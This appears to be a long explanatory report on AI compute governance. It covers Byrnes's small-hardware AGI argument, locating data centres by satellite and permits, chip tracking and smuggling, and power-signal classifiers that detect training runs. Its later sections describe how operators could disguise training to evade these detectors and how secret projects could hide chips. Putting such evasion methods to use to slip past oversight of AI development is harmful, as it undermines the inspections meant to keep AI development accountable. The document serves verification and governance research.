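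Carlsmith's central estimate implies that running one human-level AI would take two or three H100s, so the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could already run about 8 million such AIs. A small group could rent some of these chips. Some people have argued on similar grounds that AGI would be safer if it came soon, before even more chips are available, but Byrnes thinks it is already too late for that to matter much.

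### Byrnes's case for brain-like AGI

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent argument that AGI could be developed on a small computer. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it runs more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. People with the same brain design have invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text and will never run a large company without help, however much compute developers add.

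Byrnes guesses that an AI using the brain's algorithm could learn from scratch on roughly one gaming card, with a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models. By the estimate he uses for GPT-4, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He expects researchers to use around ten H100s, which would finish the training in about two months at 40% utilisation. A single RTX 4090, at the speed he gives for it, would need more than seven years. Byrnes says "many months", so his guesses differ from each other by about a factor of ten. This makes little difference to his conclusion, since ten H100s are easy to buy or rent.

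Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like AI first does something impressive, it would take only zero to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. This estimate excludes the work needed to reach that starting point, which he says is most of the total. He says that decades of research and billions of dollars haven't yet revealed how the cortex works.

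One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes replies that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, go unnoticed for a long time, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that an undiscovered algorithm is possible, but not that it is simple or that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes says it will probably take 5 to 25 years, and that nobody really knows.

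Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about the cortex too. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. If he is right, there may be no large missing piece. Another reader thought that Byrnes underestimated how complicated the brain's algorithm is, because other processes in the body may build parts of it as the brain grows. More efficient learning also may not require a new kind of AI. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes getting it from ordinary networks, by training very large ones at very high learning rates on small, carefully chosen sets of data.

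### The record since 2018

The strongest evidence against developing AGI on a small computer is that every large advance in general capability since 2018, from GPT-3 to the reasoning models, has come with more compute. GPT-5 had a smaller final training run, but it is at most a partial exception. The Tiny Recursive Model is not an exception, because it could only solve puzzles.

The pattern is what one would expect from Sutton's "bitter lesson" about general methods and computation. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* added that several newer network designs perform about as well as the Transformer but no better, and inferred that most of the gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that these designs might share a weakness that some other approach would avoid.

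Byrnes similarly thinks the record shows how language models improve and isn't evidence about an algorithm nobody has found. He correctly notes that the older LSTM networks and the Transformer already follow different scaling curves, so a new algorithm could follow another. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, while Byrnes's argument requires an algorithm with an enormous advantage on ten chips. AI research has no example of that for general ability. Sutskever's view is much more modest. He thinks the field now needs ideas more than chips, but he accepts that the best systems will still take a great deal of compute.

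Part of Byrnes's view is also becoming testable. He expected language models to remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The amount of research work OpenAI's agents were doing by August 2026 is hard to reconcile with that comparison. But they still did very little high-level planning, the kind of ability Byrnes thinks language models will never have.

### What would an observer see first?

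If Byrnes is right, the only early evidence would be research papers about small experimental models, which would look much like many other papers that lead nowhere. Two years or less before superintelligence, the new kind of AI would still be an obscure research topic with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some minor commercial uses. Its developers wouldn't need investors to pay for chips, so they would be under little pressure to release a product. A single training run might take it from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week. Ten H100s draw about 13 kilowatts, and Byrnes calls hardware on that scale "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He estimates that tens of thousands of groups and individuals would be able to train such an AI once the method was known.

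In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the writer argues instead that developers would first find a weaker, less efficient version of the algorithm, which they could combine with language models or train partly by imitation. That version would be most useful on a very large cluster. The writer imagines one that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, which is 10^27 FLOP at Carlsmith's central figure. That would take about 320,000 H100s running for ninety days, twice as many as the Grok 4 run would need in the same time. The writer expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

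The two sides also interpret the history of Go programs differently. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. The reply estimates that this step takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, and notes that Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the human range. If general intelligence required the same increase in compute, a method that reached skilled-human level on ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them to go far beyond it in the same time.

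| View | Hardware before AGI | Other signs | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About ten H100s | Papers on small models in an obscure field | Two years at most, perhaps none |
| Reply to Byrnes | A very large cluster, long before a small one is enough | Weaker systems that already do useful work | More than a year |
| Shulman and Sandberg, early arrival | One of the largest computers | Few copies, with gradual effects | More |
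| Shulman and Sandberg, late arrival | Cheap and widely available chips | Many copies soon after the software works | Less |

Byrnes doubts that the first version would run on a large cluster, because a university group or start-up that discovered the algorithm might improve it on its own machines before making it work on thousands of chips. But he thinks researchers in this field currently publish their work. If they keep doing so, a large company could copy a promising method and try it on 100,000 chips while its inventors were still using ten. Byrnes's scenario would happen as he describes only if the method looked unpromising until very late or its inventors kept it secret.

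AI agents at one of the large companies might also find the algorithm. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely and says the resulting danger would be much the same. However, an observer would see something different beforehand, because the agents would be running in data centres that are already publicly known. The decisive training run could still be small enough to use only a small part of one.

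## Can large AI computing sites be found from outside?

Outsiders can usually find the largest AI computing sites, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to overlook. Epoch AI has located sites with nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, mainly from public records and commercial satellite images. Smaller sites are much harder to find, because one with a few hundred chips looks like any other commercial building. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need would fit in a single rack. To track hardware on that scale, governments would have to count chips as they leave the factory and follow where they go.

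### What the sites look like from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with tens of thousands of chips needs a lot of cooling equipment, and most of it has to be outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute compiles its database of AI data centres, lists three signs that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories:

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
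- Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows along the walls.
- A substation connects the site to the power lines. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with metal boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building of its own.

Some sites also have their own power plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A building the size of a data centre with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

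Analysts need pictures with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of these features, and about 30 centimetres to count the fans on smaller cooling units. Such pictures can cost thousands of dollars each. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free pictures with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show a newly cleared field or a large new building.

The Federation of American Scientists says satellite pictures are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. Epoch AI normally starts its searches with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, its researchers learned from a newspaper article that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. They looked through satellite pictures of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because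 they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI has also found sites by luck, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio.

Permits often give more detail than pictures. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each, and some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. But plans change after companies file them, and many countries publish much less.

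### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of their fans. An analyst can then estimate a site's power in two steps:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

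IT power is the power that computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts of cooling by standard conversions. Cooling capacity lies between the power used by the computing equipment and the power used by the whole facility. If the facility uses 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment (a PUE of 1.2), that equipment could use between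 about 175 and 210 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's results have been between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison, and it thinks 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it adjusted the model after seeing some of those estimates, so the model may do worse on new sites.

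Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. To catch such errors, it uses several kinds of evidence when possible. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

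The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the IT power. If the owner hasn't said which chips it uses, Epoch AI guesses from what the company was buying at the time, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. It divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, then converts the result to H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chip speeds for less precise, eight-bit numbers, at which an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice the figure used earlier. The result depends heavily on the type of chip, as Epoch AI's figures for four sites show.

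| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 kW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.9 kW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 kW |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW |

(Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at the 1.5 million H100-equivalents mentioned earlier, probably because the two figures are from different dates.) The New Carlisle site uses the most power of the four but does less computing than Abilene or Colossus 2. A site with 190 megawatts of IT power would hold about 235,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio but only about 90,000 at Horinger's. An error about the chips can therefore change an estimate of a site's computing capacity more than an error about the fans.

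Epoch AI's log for another site shows how quickly these numbers can change. Until mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 158 megawatts and 88,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite picture from 15 May showed a third building almost complete, so Epoch AI assumed it would open by the end of June. By its estimate, the new building raised the site's power by half but more than doubled its computing capacity. No picture showed which chips were inside or that they had been switched on.

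### How much has Epoch AI found?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the share had risen to 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, because nobody knows exactly how much AI hardware exists or is in use.

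A site that Epoch AI hasn't found isn't necessarily secret, because the institute concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and began with the United States. It says many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing capacity. Some large data centres also lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

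A single location can hold a significant share of a country's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is based on satellite pictures, company statements and the chips Huawei had available. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. According to an unconfirmed report, it could eventually grow to 50 buildings. Satellite pictures would show the new buildings long before anyone installed chips in them.

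Even a perfect map of large computing sites would not show who uses them, because AI developers rent much of their hardware, often under secret contracts.

### Checking what companies say

Satellite pictures are more useful for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check claims by Khazna, which is building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the metal frame approached completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had promised to open the site by September 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

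The second case was the original Colossus site in Memphis. Analysts saw a third substation about the same size as a 150-megawatt one, and inferred that it had the same capacity. The local utility later confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

According to the Federation, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but pictures taken from a chartered aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra ones. It later received permission for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12.

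Ordinary pictures show less about a site once construction ends. They can show a fan but not how fast it turns, and cars in the car park show only that people are there. Thermal cameras could help, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to tell when a site starts operating and what kind of cooling it has.

Thermal satellites could detect large AI computing sites without anyone flying near them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking for heat from roofs, chillers and substations, and thinks HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, would probably detect it. The satellite's pixels are 3.5 metres across, which is too coarse to count most fans but may be enough to tell a running building from an idle one. The study didn't test this. Heat also can't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

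### How small can a site be and still stand out?

The most systematic attempt to answer this question is *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. It compares computing sites of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them to find the site size at which international limits on AI would become unenforceable.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Comparable buildings | FLOP in ninety days |
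|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or long rows of chillers | Large cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry | 3 × 10^26 (over half of Grok 4) |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Chemical plants, paper mills, university campuses | 3 × 10^25 (more than GPT-4) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 3 × 10^24 (about DeepSeek-V3) |
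| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 3 × 10^23 (about GPT-3) |

The last column assumes 40% utilisation, as before. Koopmanschap and Barten say little about what sites of the largest size look like, so the top row scales up their power figure and uses Epoch AI's descriptions of cooling. Their figure is about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At the 1.3 kilowatts used earlier for actual H100s, the second row would be 13 megawatts.

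A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of space, and just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so 3% is still a large number, but most of those presumably have small rooftop towers. A data centre of this size would have tall towers on the ground.

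At 1,000 H100-equivalents, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a site from other buildings, because air-cooled chillers are enough and many hospitals and offices have the same kind. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) as evidence that satellites can find sites in practice. The program uses satellite pictures to classify whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

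The 10-megawatt boundary is uncertain because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the program might find some of those too. Four misses are also very little evidence for a boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Amazon's buildings without visible fans suggest that some sites well above 10 megawatts could be hard to spot.

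A wide search needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If the program examined a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have 1,000 buildings to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite pictures as a first filter, then checking other kinds of evidence.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, because their demand stays nearly flat while most businesses use much less power at night. But smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world also had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which would not have been used to train AI. Electricity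 records and pictures work better together, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power.

A 10-megawatt site would be too small to notice in national electricity statistics. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity and 3,000 times what the site would need. The local utility's records would be more useful, but an outside observer can't get them without the utility's cooperation, which a rival country would have little reason to grant.

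This assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. A determined owner could weaken several of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

The size of the smallest visible site matters because several proposed agreements would ban training runs much smaller than frontier ones. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, four limit the size of a run. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP, one is 10^25 and two are 10^27. Reaching these limits in ninety days would take about 320, 3,200 and 320,000 H100s. Only a site with 320,000 H100s is clearly large enough to find from above. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor any group of more than about 16 H100s, which together use roughly as much power as a small restaurant.

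More efficient chips will gradually make the problem worse, because cooling equipment reveals only how much power a site uses. If satellites can reliably find only sites of 10 megawatts or more, the fall in OpenAI's power use per chip described earlier implies that a site just below that size could do about 70% more computing at the end of 2025 than two years before.

### Counting chips instead

The other way to find hidden computing is to compare the number of chips made with the number whose location is known. This is feasible because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging that connects them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could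 therefore record nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complicated.

Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's count of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder but estimate that about a million chips would still be missing, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

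That million is a judgement, and the total could easily be off by as much. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI estimates chip sales from financial reports and industry analysts' work. An error of only 5% in the 20.2 million total would be about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has also located less than half of the world's AI hardware, though it can name the owners of more than three quarters.

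Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling goes unrecorded, so researchers have to extrapolate from court cases and press reports. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s and in one place, they could have completed most of the Grok 4 training run in ninety days, but the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

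Governments could reduce this uncertainty by requiring chips to support location checks. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the answer takes to arrive. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and have to go there and back, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in.

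The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require location checks for exported AI chips. A congressional committee has recommended passing it, along with measures against shell companies and remote access to chips abroad. Location checks by themselves wouldn't affect Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where their owners say they are. The checks would also do little about the millions of chips already in use, unless their makers could add the feature through a software update.

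### How much could stay hidden?

The most detailed public estimates of hidden computing come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, an agreement in which the United States and China slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Under this agreement, the two governments would find most existing chips in large data centres and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

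People have quoted several different results from this work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The project itself estimated that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States clear evidence of it. People discussing the scenario also mention hidden projects with 1.5 million and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

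These figures are compatible if we measure them against the scenario's forecast of roughly 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the start of 2029.

| Figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Chips that governments could locate | 3 million left over | 1.5% |
| 0.1–1.4% | Range for what China could divert (80% interval) | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
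| 1.5 million | Median for a secret project, before allowing for its discovery | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | Secret project assumed in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The 98.5% figure therefore seems to reflect the pessimistic end of the range. At the median, governments would miss less than 1%. The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project. The 500,000 figure is an assumption in one branch of the story.

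Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips are about 5% of today's total, a much larger share than in the AI Futures Project's estimate. But Epoch AI's researchers work from public sources, while the AI Futures Project assumes that both governments can inspect buildings and demand sales records, and that the American government does this competently. Most of the 200 million chips in the project's estimate didn't exist at the end of 2025, so governments could record them as they leave the factory if they started soon enough. The estimate is a forecast about an agreement that nobody has signed, though, and members of the project have said that they disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

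Even a small share would be a lot of computing by current standards. In ninety days, 500,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4's training run. The AI Futures Project worries less about this because it thinks progress depends mainly on compute. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents are used openly for AI research, 200 times as many as in the secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that the secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive military advantage.

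A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that researchers might publish a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough, as Byrnes expects. Partly for this reason, the plan tries to slow the discovery of better methods. If that failed, the secret project's 200-fold disadvantage might no longer protect anyone. At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 500,000 H100s could run about 200,000 human-level AIs.

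## Can power measurements show that a site is training a model?

A power meter can probably show that a known data centre is running a large training job, because the chips in such a job work in step and the site's power use rises and falls with them. The evidence is still limited. Researchers have recognised training on single chips with high accuracy, but they have tested the method for whole sites only on simulated data. A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place, and it may not detect small experiments at all.

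### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every chip does its share of the calculation, then the chips exchange results so that they all apply the same update to the model. The chips use more power while calculating than while exchanging results. In a model of power use based on published measurements of data centres, each cycle takes about a second, calculation takes up 55–80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

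For an H100 running at its maximum of 700 watts, a 30% drop is about 210 watts. If 10,000 chips drop by that much at the same moment, the site's power falls by 2.1 megawatts. If each chip's power varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the site's power would swing by only about 21 kilowatts, because the combined fluctuation would grow with the square root of the number of chips.

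Inference has no such rhythm. People send requests at irregular times, and the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the work in each step keeps changing. Different servers also aren't synchronized. Power use at a site that serves customers still fluctuates, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies instead of concentrated at one.

### Recognising training on a single chip

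In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models, in training and in inference, and of 25 non-AI tasks such as sorting numbers or copying data.

They then trained a classifier to label each recording as training, inference or not AI work. The classifier used 30 features of the recording, most of which describe how the signal divides between fast and slow fluctuations. It correctly labeled 97% of recordings, all from models it had not seen before. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55% of them.

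A single chip has no other chips to exchange results with, so the classifier relied instead on a brief drop in power use when the chip rewrites the parameters in memory, after calculating how to adjust them. Inference never changes the parameters, so it has no such drop. Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer readings, so the probe was much faster than it needed to be.

The test was easier than a real inspection would be. In the inference recordings, the models processed prompts without generating answers, so the recordings don't represent a service with real users. Gargiulo and Kulp also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. All the recordings came from one chip.

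Nvidia's chips also report their power use, temperature, memory use and a few other readings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of data were nearly always enough. A classifier that had learned from one type of data-centre chip was at least 90% accurate on the other data-centre chips, but classifiers that had learned from gaming cards often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

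The classifier's false-alarm rate was 3.06%, which could cause trouble when few of the monitored chips are training. If 10 out of 1,000 chips were training, the classifier would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Longer observation would help only if the classifier didn't keep making the same mistake about the same workload.

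### Finding the rhythm in a whole site's power

An inspector is more likely to get access to a site's main power cables than to each of its chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a meter on those cables would be enough to detect training. They simulated a site because companies keep detailed measurements of whole sites secret. The main job, either a large training run or inference, had 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They then tested whether a detector could identify which type of main job was running.

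Looking for a single fixed frequency doesn't work well, because the rhythm of a real run drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It has four steps:

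1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of every rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compare it with the median strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest rhythm, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold, chosen so that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

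The score is an average over the frames:

**score = average of [ln(strength of the followed rhythm ÷ median strength) − frequency steps since the last frame]**

The threshold was about 0.91. A rhythm at a constant frequency would reach it if it were about 2.5 times as strong as the median. In one inference example, the best path scored only 0.73 because it just connected random peaks.

When the rhythm was steady, the tracker found every training run, and a simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98%. With moderate drift, the tracker still found every run, but the simpler test found only 23%. With the largest drift, the tracker found 96%. An approximation of the best possible test found all of them, so a better detector could add little if the operator isn't hiding anything.

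A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would still cause about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results of successive recordings and raised an alarm only when the accumulated evidence was strong. This method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

### What kind of meter would work?

A meter that takes a few readings per second is fast enough, but ordinary electricity records are far too coarse. To follow a rhythm, a meter normally has to take at least two readings per cycle. The tracker searches up to 1.7 cycles per second, which implies about 3.4 readings per second. In the simulation, two readings per second were enough. At that rate, rhythms above one cycle per second show up as false slower ones, much as a fast wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly, and the tracker could follow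 those. A meter with a filter that removes false rhythms would need about 3.4 readings per second.

Each reading must also average power over no more than half a second. A one-second average spans a whole cycle of a typical training run, so the cycle nearly disappears from the data. The tracker found only 32% of runs when the meter averaged over one second. Hourly utility records can show that a site is busy, but they are too coarse to show cycles this short.

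Grid operators want data centres to smooth out these swings because large synchronised loads can disturb the power supply. Equipment that a site installs to do this could also weaken the signal at the main meter, in which case inspectors would need another meter closer to the chips.

### What the rhythm can't show

The main weakness of the site-level results is that they come from simulations rather than a real site. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training runs on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. The threshold depends on what normal inference looks like, so if real inference is more regular than the simulated kind, the false-alarm rate could be well above 1%. The researchers plan to measure a real group of chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

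Some inference is probably more regular. A company that runs a large batch of test questions through a model may repeat nearly identical steps for hours, and some servers only process prompts. Some scientific programs also alternate between calculation and communication. The hardware itself can produce a rhythm too. On a single A100, power management caused a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, within the range the tracker searches. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of such signals from their instruments, and inspectors could do the same for each site.

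Small experiments cause the opposite problem, because they barely change a site's power use. On one A100, the rhythm of training changed the chip's power use by only about 0.4%. Eight H100s were enough for about half of the inventions in Barnett's survey. If the power use of all eight dropped by 30% at once, the change would be at most 1.7 kilowatts, or about one part in 80,000 of the total power at a site with 100,000 H100s. The tracker isn't meant to find such runs, because its threshold treats small training runs with about 1% of the site's power as background.

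Whether power measurements can reveal medium-sized runs is less clear. In the simulations, the tracker found every main run, but none used less than 20% of the site's peak power. If Lee's estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta site is right, a GPT-4-sized run spread over a month would need only about 4% of that site's capacity. A run of a given size takes up the smallest share of the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find from above.

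Other training methods may not produce the same rhythm in power use. With DiLoCo, the decentralised method described earlier, groups of chips can work for hundreds of steps before they synchronise, so their power use may not rise and fall together. Reinforcement learning could be even harder to recognise, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which is inference. The recordings of training on real chips came mostly from ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, so they don't show how well any of these classifiers would recognise a large reinforcement learning run.

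The detection rates above are for operators who don't try to hide training. With deliberate disguise, detection in the hardest cases fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's, though an extra test raised the latter to at least 98%. In the simulated site, the most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the tracker still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small real experiment, the same disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93%.

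These results are encouraging for inspectors, since a developer that needs nearly twice the compute to disguise training loses much of the benefit of cheating. But this increase was measured on a model with only 30 million parameters, and the researchers tested only the disguises they could think of.

### Checking what the operator says it is running

Another approach is to have the operator list everything its chips will do, then look for anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings of its supply current. The detector learned what the permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) looks like, without any examples of training. It raised an alarm when at least three of five successive recordings didn't look like permitted work.

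The detector flagged all 188 short episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, typically within three seconds. About a quarter of them are weaker evidence because they began while an alarm was already on. In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the detector raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. The chip ran inference for only half an hour of that time, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms per hour during inference.

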